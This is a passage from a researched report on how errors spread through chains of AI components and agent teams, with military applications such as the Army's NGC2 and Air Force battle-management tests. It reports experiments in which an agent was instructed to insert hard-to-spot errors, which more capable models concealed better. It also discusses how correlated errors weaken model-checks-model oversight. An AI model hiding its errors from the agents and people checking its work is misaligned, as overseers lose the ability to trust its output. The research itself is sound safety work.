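
| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
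| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The program's designers had wrongly assumed that the detector mattered more than the reranker. Repairing the language model alone achieved little because most captions with bad wording had other faults too. Repairing the reranker also had a limit, since for 19.2 percent of the photographs, most of the workers found no good caption among its ten highest-rated ones. An officer who chooses among three recommended breaching sites has the same problem if the best site is not on the list.

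The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything at once, so on average the repairs did not interfere with each other much, though in individual cases they did. One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a sentence about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. That drop is seven captions in 1,000 and could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found several cases in which the language model could not make a sensible sentence out of a correct word.

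Some bad captions could not be traced to a single faulty component. In one case, the detector listed a blender that was not in the photograph, but gave it a score of only 0.57. The language model included the blender in an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Any of the three components could have prevented the mistake.

### When an improvement makes the system worse

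A downstream component can learn during training to correct an upstream component's errors. If engineers then remove those errors, the correction introduces new ones.

Suppose the brigade's mine detector misses one mine in five at every site. The recommender's developers trained it on past breaches in which engineers later counted every mine, so it has learned to add a quarter to each count. It must now choose between two fictional sites, east and west. As before, each mine lowers a site's score by 3 points out of 100.

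| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Mines in the ground | 20 | 10 |
| Points off for guns and difficult ground | 10 | 45 |
| Correct score | 30 | 25 |
| Mines the old detector reports | 16 | 8 |
| Score with the old detector | 30 | 25 |
| Mines the new detector reports | 20 | 10 |
| Score with the new detector | 15 | 17.5 |

The old detector's counts are wrong, but the recommender adjusts them and produces correct scores. The new detector finds every mine and would score perfectly if tested alone. But the recommender still adds a quarter to each count, so it uses 25 mines for the east and 12.5 for the west, and ranks the worse site first.

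Retraining the recommender on the new counts would fix this, because it would learn not to add to them. But someone has to tell its developers about the update, and they need enough examples from the new detector.

Making one model better at its own job can make a downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "self-defeating improvement" and reports examples in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model in the system estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and other models use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians.

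A new version of the distance model reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but after retraining, one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100, and another with a different design fell from 33.64 to 32.78. One pedestrian detector dropped much further, from 34.42 to 27.64. Another pedestrian detector hardly changed on the same measure but did worse when the researchers scored it on a view from above.

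The car detectors got worse because the new distance model was better within 20 meters but worse beyond, and most cars were farther away. The pedestrian result is more surprising because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new model was better. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to training. The detectors had also learned from distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and this made them worse at learning the shape of a person. When the researchers trained the worst-affected detector on nearby pedestrians only, the new distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20, still slightly below the 34.42 it had scored before either change.

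The choice of measure explains part of this. The engineers had trained the old model to minimize errors in distance. They trained the new one to minimize errors in disparity, the shift between the two camera images from which the system calculates distance, and they also used disparity to decide which model was better. A test in meters might have favored the old model. The finding still matters, because developers usually choose a component's test without knowing exactly what every downstream tool needs. Better data was also worth having in principle, since the first car detector would have scored 68.06 with perfect distances.

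Wu and colleagues describe another way that improving one component can make the whole system worse, which is that the updated component starts to duplicate another. Suppose a minefield contains 70 metal mines and 30 plastic ones. One detector finds all the metal mines. A second finds all the plastic mines and 30 of the metal ones, so together they find all 100. An update raises the second detector's total from 60 to 70, but it now finds only the metal mines, so the two together find 70. Retraining downstream components cannot recover the plastic mines, because neither detector finds them anymore.

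Changes that are harmless individually can also cause harm when combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting faked medical images that revises its own instructions as it works. In one configuration, it adopted seven changes in a single batch, each safe on its own. Afterwards it recognized 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes, and ten more rounds of revision did not restore the balance. This was one of 49 recorded runs, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not that it is common.

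### How teams of language models fail

Most recent experiments study agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them plan a step, carry it out with a tool, observe the result and repeat. Developers combine agents into a team by giving them roles, such as writing a program or testing it. Agents send each other ordinary text, so software can't reject a bad message by checking its format.

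Many researchers describe the failures of such teams with MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues at UC Berkeley published in 2025 with more than 1,600 recorded runs. The modes fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents that misunderstand or ignore one another, and inadequate checking of results. People who applied the taxonomy to the same runs mostly agreed on what had gone wrong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

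A failure mode matters less if it is just as common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares runs from three newer models. The largest difference between failed and successful runs was in incorrect verification, in which an agent checks a result and gets the check wrong. It appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83 and 43 percent with Kimi-K2, and 94 and 50 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. Needless repetition of steps appeared in 71 percent of Gemini's failed runs, but also in 59 percent of its successful ones.

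These figures probably overstate how many failures a better check would prevent. A run that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition passed any check it contained, so a reviewer who knows the outcome will tend to find fault with the check. Still, the result fits the Belgrade bombing, where staff checked the target several times without using evidence that could have exposed the mistake.

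*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so they can go unnoticed. When the researchers gave several language models the same final answers and the correct solutions, their explanations of what had caused the failures differed. Such explanations are therefore weaker evidence than a repair experiment, in which researchers change the suspected cause and see whether the result changes.

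MAST's original teams shared one workspace and one coordinating program, which military tools from different companies usually will not. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate taxonomy for agents that each keep private information. Some MAST failures, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, disappear in that setting, while others, such as the failure to ask for clarification, get worse. There are also new failures. An agent may never discover that another agent has the capability it needs, or the discovery may depend on how somebody worded the capability's description. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a problem of this type, since air traffic control knew what the aircraft was and the crew had no way to find out.

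### Which team structures contain an error

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each of six teams unreliable and measured the damage. The teams worked on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. The researchers either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make hard-to-spot mistakes, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default into a fifth of the lines. The other agents did not know that anything was wrong.

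Performance fell by 23.7 percent in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5 percent in flat teams, where all the agents talk to each other, and by 5.5 percent in hierarchies, where one agent receives the work of several others. The order was the same for both methods and both language models in the experiment.

In the hierarchical teams, several agents worked on the same problem, and the agent at the top could compare their answers. Huang and colleagues credit this comparison for much of the resilience. A headquarters that receives one mine count from one detector is also at the top of a hierarchy, but it has no other count to compare, so it might do no better than a chain.

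Well-formed output that did not follow the instructions caused more damage than more obvious mistakes. The clerk's 400 rounds and the recommender's blank ground got through in this way. The drop was largest in programming, at 22.6 percent, and smallest in translation, at 4.7 percent. A single wrong line can break a program, but a translation is usually still usable with a slightly wrong word. A fire plan built on coordinates is probably more like a program.

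Two defenses worked well: telling every agent to challenge the messages it received, and adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two most vulnerable teams, combining them recovered up to 96.4 percent of the lost performance. Some teams did better with errors than without them, by up to 12.1 percent, perhaps because an obvious mistake made the agents look at the problem again.

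In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers put a false statement into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In chains, the number rose one step at a time. The researchers model an agent's risk of adopting the statement as growing with the number of its neighbors that have accepted it. If each of those neighbors has a 30 percent chance of passing it on, an agent with three of them has about a 66 percent chance of adopting it (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30 percent for an agent with one. A densely connected team can therefore spread a falsehood faster than a chain, because an agent hears it from several sources that all got it from the same place.

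Even imperfect checks can stop most errors from spreading through a chain of agents. In a chain of six agents, an error must pass through five interfaces to reach the last one. If the receiving agent at each interface accepts the error 90 percent of the time, it reaches the last agent 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If checks reduce acceptance to 50 percent, it gets there only 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). This assumes that the checks are independent, but five agents built on one language model may all accept the same plausible falsehood.

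Discussion among agents is not a dependable remedy either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasting questions on which teams with different structures failed differently. A chain of agents gave a confident probability although no later stage had checked that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a team whose members criticized each other's work, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority. A team that had to reach consensus settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates. Three questions are too few to show how often this happens, but they are a reason to save each agent's estimate before the discussion, because a commander who receives only the agreed answer will not know that the agents' estimates differed.

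The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT. It tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and team structures, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget for each. When agents worked separately and the system simply combined their outputs, errors grew by a factor of 17.2. A central coordinator that checked the work held the factor to 4.4. These factors describe errors in the record of the agents' steps, not the number of tasks the team got wrong.

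Whether a team of agents did better than a single agent depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the best team structure beat a single agent by 80.8 percent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every team structure did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Military staff work includes both kinds of task. Collecting stock reports from 30 units divides easily, but planning a breach does not, because the fire plan must suit the chosen site and the supply plan must suit both. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues derived from their results identified the best structure for 87 percent of new configurations. It explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, so it is more useful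 for choosing a structure than for predicting how well that structure will work.

The ranking of chain, flat team and hierarchy is based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old, and the exact percentages are probably out of date. The more general finding, that errors spread where nobody checks the work, has reappeared with newer models. Better models may not remove the problem. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions to make it err, the average damage was 11.4 percent with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 percent with the more capable GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was better at following instructions to hide its errors. A model that errs by accident is a different case, but its errors may also be harder to spot if it is more fluent.

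### How often different models make the same mistake

Checks and comparisons work only if the checker is right when the other component is wrong. Many developers use models from different companies for this reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly.

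When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. On a set of 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, 71 models matched in this way 60 percent of the time on average, compared with one time in three by chance. In a larger set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes but seem to share more of the ones they still make.

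Part of the agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. Neither explanation removes the practical problem, because a second opinion should catch tempting wrong answers.

The 60 percent figure counts only cases where both models are already wrong, so it does not show how often that happens. Kohli (2026) measured this more directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example on whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the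 time, compared with an expected 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of the same quality.

Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 amount to 2.18 effective votes, and an unlimited number of such judges would amount to only about 2.6 (1/0.391). The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel.

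Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. A task with clearer answers might produce more independent mistakes. The same measure gave human annotators 5.8 effective votes on this task, so they also shared errors, but fewer than the models did.

Correlations between pairs of tools can still miss the most dangerous case, in which every check fails at once. Suppose three tools each misjudge 10 of 100 sites, and every pair shares exactly four mistakes. All three may be wrong about the same four sites, or each pair may share a different four, in which case at least one tool is right about each site. A table of pairwise results would look the same in both cases.

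*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. The rate of shared failure was 7.9 percent on programming tasks and 12.7 percent on graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options.

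Shared grading could account for some of these cases. Chen reports that an earlier version of the grading software mis-scored models that gave wordy answers. If a grader or an answer key is wrong about a problem, all 67 models will seem to fail on it together, as if they shared a blind spot. A test range that graded every tool against the same faulty map would give the same false impression.

If all the models are wrong on the same 5.2 percent of questions, neither a vote nor a program that picks one model's answer can be right on more than 94.8 percent. Getting close to that limit is also hard. In a smaller test with 15 models, the best model was right 92.3 percent of the time, and a perfect chooser would have been right 96.7 percent of the time. A program trained to choose the right model for each question closed almost none of that gap.

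### What this means for using one model to check another

When one model grades another, the errors they share raise the measured accuracy. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of four-option questions correctly, and developers grade it against the answers of another model that is right 80 percent of the time. Both are right on 65 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 15 percent. If their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, the grader approves the 65 percent and another 9 percent that are wrong, so the measured accuracy is 74 percent. If the wrong answers matched only by chance, one time in three, the measured accuracy would be 70 percent, which happens to be correct. In real data, Kim and colleagues found that grading models systematically overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

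Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the rate at which two checkers both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate that independent errors would produce, and the second is the increase from shared errors. In a hypothetical example, two checkers each accept 10 percent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept the same false claim 4.2 percent of the time, rather than the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent. Replacing one checker with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the rate of shared acceptance to 3.3 percent. Halving both checkers' error rates at the original correlation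 would lower the rate of shared acceptance to 2.0 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models whose internal workings are public. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but their rate of shared false acceptance was slightly higher, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. Buying the checker from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, and choosing a more accurate checker usually helps more.

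The researchers also propose a test that needs no answer key. Testers give a model two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "the south site has more mines than the north site" and "the south site does not have more mines than the north site". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, which testers can detect without checking the sites for mines. This is valuable for military tools because the truth about a minefield is often unknown until someone crosses it.

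But the test catches only contradictions. A model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, and two such models will agree. Among models with their bias toward answering "yes" removed, the test caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the data, and missed the rest because the answers were consistent. The breaching recommender would pass because it treats the south site as lightly mined however anyone words the question.

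All of this assumes that both models receive the same information, which is the easiest assumption to change. A second language model that reads the same intelligence summary lacks the same facts as the first. A simple program that compares the number of mines with the area photographed could stop the breaching error, despite being far less intelligent than either model, because it uses a fact that the summary left out.

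### What carries over to military planning

The experiments used captions, street scenes, programming, mathematics, forecasts and exam questions. None of these tasks involved an enemy, and most had answers that were already known, so the specific rates should not be used in a military safety calculation. For example, if two language models make the same mistake 60 percent of the time, it does not follow that two mine detectors will too.

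The figure for military tools could be higher or lower. Detectors that use different sensors, such as an infrared camera and a ground-penetrating radar, fail for different physical reasons, unlike language models trained on much the same text. But pictures of a newly introduced mine are scarce, and separate developers may train on the same few. An enemy can also look for a disguise that fools several detectors at once, whereas the researchers who introduced the errors in Huang and colleagues' experiment did not adapt to the team's defenses.

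Many military components are not language models. A mine detector that feeds a terrain map and a scoring program is more like the captioning system and the car detector than a team of agents. The older experiments by Nushi and Wu and their colleagues may therefore be more relevant, even though they used models that are now obsolete. The agent studies matter most where language models summarize reports, draft plans or pass instructions between tools, as Claude reportedly did within Maven.

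Some results follow from how the components connect, so they hold for any type of model. A component trained on another's errors can fail when those errors disappear, whether it processes words or radar returns. A vote among tools cannot select the right site if every tool has rejected it. An army can rely on these results without repeating the experiments, but it would still have to measure how often they affect its own systems.

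Planning is also a harder case than most of the laboratory tasks. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that agents do best where software can verify the output and errors surface quickly, as in programming. They struggle with long-term planning because there is no correct answer to compare a plan with, and early errors affect every later step. The inspector that helped Huang and colleagues' teams recover worked largely on problems with definite answers, so it is unknown how well it would do with a fire plan.

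The experiments also leave out the commander. People repaired and rated the captions in Nushi and colleagues' study, but nobody had to approve a recommendation under time pressure, with a reputation or a life at stake. An officer might catch errors that every model missed, or might approve them faster because several models agreed. To measure this, researchers would need to have officers work through plans containing planted errors.

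Cost hardly justifies the lack of such studies. Chen spent about $270 on the reported experiments with 67 models. Officers' time would cost much more, but a basic study would need no secret data. Researchers could use public terrain maps and an invented minefield, so they would know where every mine was.

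## The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army is already connecting far more tools than any of these experiments did. Its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system puts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors into one interface, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The applications handle tasks including planning, drone operations, electronic warfare and tracking units on a map. Two divisions tested prototypes for about ten months, and in July 2026 the Army announced that the system was "ready to scale".

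*III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps started replacing an older network with the basic version of NGC2 in September. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but it has no detailed schedule and no estimate of the total cost, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

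### Which connections are public

GAO's list of NGC2's layers matches the four that Ellis described, except that it has an infrastructure layer of computers and storage instead of an integration layer. Applications both read from the data layer and publish to it, so one application's output can become another's input.

The suppliers of the data layer are also public. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, in charge of a common version of the layer for all units, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry carry data between the battlefield and the cloud. Raft provides directories of available data and services, and tools that convert data between formats.

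Until then, Anduril had been testing one version with the 4th Infantry Division while Lockheed Martin tested another with the 25th. Lockheed's prototype concentrated on the data layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*. Testers could have sent the same drone report through both versions and looked for differences. A common version removes that check, and a conversion tool that misreads a field will misread it in every division. But a common version also lets the Army decide once what an empty field means, which would have prevented the breaching recommender's mistake.

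Some of the paths between applications are also known. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes 4th Division exercises in which AI models reviewed sensor data and nominated targets, and a commander decided whether to order a fire mission. In May 2026 the 25th Division connected sensors, artillery and airspace management through one data platform. A wrongly identified target could therefore affect both the artillery's fire and the airspace that controllers clear for it.

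How failures would spread between the applications has to be inferred, because the Army does not appear to have published a list of which ones read each other's output. With 40 applications, there are 780 possible pairs. It is also not public whether an entry keeps its date and source when another application uses it, whether several applications depend on the same AI model, or what an application does when the data it needs is missing. In October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*), so any list of the connections between applications would soon need updating.

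### The "very high risk" memo

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo about the security of the Anduril prototype. Pomerleau first reported the story in the Breaking Defense article *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Chiulli saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

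Reuters also obtained the memo, and its report appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system did not log what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed to be assessed. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

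The logs that would expose the spies and careless insiders Chiulli wrote about are also needed to trace innocent mistakes. Suppose a commander discovers that a unit listed with 400 rounds has only 40. The 400 could have come from a clerk, an older stock system, or a tool that converted pallets to rounds incorrectly. The staff can't tell which from the number alone, but a log of where it came from would identify the source. Without one, they can correct the number but not the cause, and a faulty conversion tool will produce another wrong number the next day.

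Logs are just as useful for finding what an error went on to affect. If the system had recorded which applications read the 400 before someone corrected it, the staff would know which forecasts and orders to recall. Otherwise they would have to recheck everything that might have used it, or risk missing something important.

Restoring the missing log of users' actions would solve only part of this problem, because one program can write a value and another can read it without any user acting. To trace the breaching recommender's error, investigators would also need each program's inputs, outputs and version number.

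Reviewing the outside companies' code would not have helped with that error either, because a security scan looks for ways an attacker could get in. The mine detector could pass the scan and still deliver a list that doesn't show which ground was unsearched.

Anduril told Reuters the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. This is compatible with the memo, because the reported counts were for other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. In The Sunday Guardian's copy of the Reuters report, Garciga adds that many issues took only days or weeks to fix and that one application still had some vulnerabilities.

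The worst gaps may have closed quickly, since the prototype was only months old. But these replies are too general to show whether the system now records what each application does with the data or only who has logged in. Members of Congress wanted more proof. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a defense bill in December 2025 would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until the Army secretary sent them a report.

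The evidence of monitoring is better by the summer of 2026. Axios reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised.

Quarantine is a good defense against an intruder, but it is less likely to stop a wrong mine count, because a detector that sends a wrong count in the usual format is behaving normally. Quarantine could also create a new problem if the system isolates a detector but leaves its last reports in the data layer, because other applications may keep using those reports as though they were current.

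### From Fort Carson to the Mojave

Anduril had a prototype running in a field test eight weeks after it won the contract. At Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers used its artillery software to fire 26 live howitzer missions alongside crews using the older system. In an account quoted by Reuters, Anduril contrasts a team "struggling with delays" with another "firing digitally in seconds". The comparison measures how fast a fire mission reaches the gun, so wrong target coordinates would not have changed the result.

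The 4th Division was scheduled to hold an exercise called Ivy Sting every month from August 2025 to March 2026. The Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote a detailed report on the one that ran from January into February. According to GAO's summary, the command saw progress in the AI applications and in exchanging data with other services and allies. It judged the communications links "resilient and effective", though the exercise had not pushed them to full capacity.

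The testers left two subjects for later events, and both matter a great deal for the spread of errors. The first was how the data layer works with the cloud when the network is weak or jammed. An application that loses its connection may keep showing old enemy positions as if they were current. The second was data translation, during which a count of pallets can be mislabeled as a count of rounds.

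In May 2026, the whole division fought through simulated cyber and electronic attacks in the Ivy Mass exercise. In July, about 10,000 of its soldiers spent ten days facing an opposing force in the Mojave Desert during Project Convergence-Capstone 6. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* is based partly on four days there and conversations with dozens of soldiers, officials and vendors. Troops liked the live tracking of friendly units and some of the AI applications, but their connections dropped fairly often. Equipment also overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

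Soldiers also complained that some applications did not display all the data they needed. This may have been only an inconvenience, but an unmarked gap in the data on enemy positions could mislead a staff, as it did in the breaching example.

Axios reports that some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard is a separate record, so it can expose a mistake on the tablet, although it is slow and easily goes out of date. The Army will presumably want soldiers to stop using whiteboards.

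On July 29 the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale. Ellis, who commands the 4th Division, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). General Christopher LaNeve said the Army would drop anything that had not performed as advertised, though officials did not say which parts that might be. They expect later units to adopt the system faster than the two test divisions did. Those units will get a more mature product but have less time to learn its quirks before they depend on it.

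### What the Army has and has not measured

The public accounts of these exercises contain very few measurements. The Army says NGC2 lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, but gives no figures. Reporters describe lost connections without saying how many there were or how long they lasted. The security data consist of the memo's vulnerability counts and the one quarantined application. There is no published rate of wrong target nominations or count of errors that passed from one application to another.

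The Army may well have some of these numbers, since its testers wrote reports on several exercises. GAO summarizes only a little of those reports. Outsiders still cannot tell whether "ready to scale" means that the AI models were usually right or mainly that the equipment kept working in the heat.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that reports to Congress on whether new systems work in realistic conditions, has not yet given an independent answer either. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a chapter on an older Army command-post system but none on NGC2. The report covers the year that ended in September 2025, when the exercises had barely begun. The next annual report will be the first that could cover Ivy Mass and Capstone 6.

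GAO is also independent of the Army, but it examined the program's schedule, cost and purchasing methods. It notes that the Army rated both prototypes as having low technical risk. That rating is about whether the companies can build the system, while Chiulli's "very high risk" is about whether an enemy could get into it. Neither rating covers the chance that two applications will each work properly but misinterpret each other's output.

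### The Air Force's comparison with human planners

The Air Force has published more numbers, from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In each two-week event, software teams write AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. They then try the new tools in similar scenarios. Each of the three sprints in 2025 tested tools for a single step in the decision process. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, connected three steps.

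| Event | Task | Without the AI tools | With the AI tools | Tools in a chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for given targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | No |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Work out a full course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable and valid | Under 1 minute; 97% for the best tool | No |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, choose weapons and plan | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in that time, by one captain's estimate | Yes, three |

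The tools were clearly faster, but officers gave different accounts of the quality of the options they generated in DASH-2. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said some of the options would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the software's error rate was about the same as people's. A single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

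An equal error rate is less reassuring when a tool produces far more solutions. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30 percent of 6,000 were invalid, battle managers would have 1,800 bad recommendations and no time to find them. The tools ranked their answers, so the error rate among the top few for each problem matters most, but Ohlund did not give it.

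Some of the wrong answers in the early sprints came from the tools having no weather data, which the Air Force had not given them, the squadron's commander said. A person would have asked about the weather, but the software produced recommendations without it. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the DASH-3 simulation still lacked weather, and that organizers announced effects such as a closed airfield manually.

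In DASH-3, seven teams built tools that generated courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base. The Air Force scored each option on whether it was "viable and tactically valid". Of the best tool's options, 97 percent passed, compared with 48 percent of those from the human teams. Neither Henley nor Ohlund explains what an option had to do to pass, how many options the Air Force scored, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

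The comparison also favored the software in several ways, most of which Ohlund pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, not the average. The organizers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, put the participants under time pressure, and gave them about 20 pages of new material to remember. An experienced joint staff would probably have scored higher than 48 percent. However, the tools faced the same unfamiliar problems, and staffs in real wars also face situations they have not practiced.

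The most important caveat for a connected system is that the company with the winning tool had prepared the briefing material beforehand. It adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, which in effect repaired the interface before the test began. In a fielded system, the input would come from another program, and nobody would have time to clean it.

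Generating courses of action is also only one of the Air Force's 13 steps for producing an executable plan. If each step were right 97 percent of the time and errors were independent, all 13 would be right in about 67 percent of plans (0.97¹³). The same calculation for people who are right 48 percent of the time gives about one sound plan in 14,000. Human staffs clearly do better than that, partly because people at later steps correct earlier mistakes. The 67 percent figure could be too low for the same reason, but only if the later tools or their users can recognize a bad input.

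### Three tools in a row

The May 2026 event could have tested that. Each simulation used three tools built by different teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The first identified things that might require action, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third planned the support those capabilities would need. An orchestrator program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the companies' tools could "seamlessly" exchange data and the categories that give it meaning.

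The shared categories are a real achievement, because the mine detector and the breaching recommender lacked them. But tools that share categories can still pass wrong values to each other. If the first tool mistook a decoy for a missile launcher, the other two could plan a sound attack on it, and judges who scored only the final plan might well call it viable and valid. They would catch the error only if they compared the plan with what was in the scenario.

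The Air Force was still analyzing the data when DefenseScoop reported on the event. Ohlund described faster decisions and more options but gave no error rates. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that battle managers and companies at a later sprint could watch measurements of each run as it happened, but it gives no accuracy figures either.

The Air Force is well placed to get them. It owns the orchestrator, so it can replace one company's tool with another's, or with answers that people have checked, and see how the final plan changes. Nushi and colleagues did the same with their captioning program. The Air Force also writes the scenarios, so it knows which launchers are decoys. The practice simulations in DASH-2 lasted 45 minutes, so one more would give it enough time to plant a false identification in the first tool's output and see whether anyone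 further along noticed.

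## What military testing rules require of connected AI

The Air Force could choose to run that experiment. The Pentagon's testing rules determine whether anyone has to run one like it before a connected system reaches troops, and the breaching recommender is a good case for examining those rules. The recommender counted ground that the drone had never photographed as clear. To find that flaw, a tester has to run the results of an incomplete flight through the mine detector and the recommender, then compare the ranking with the actual locations of the mines.

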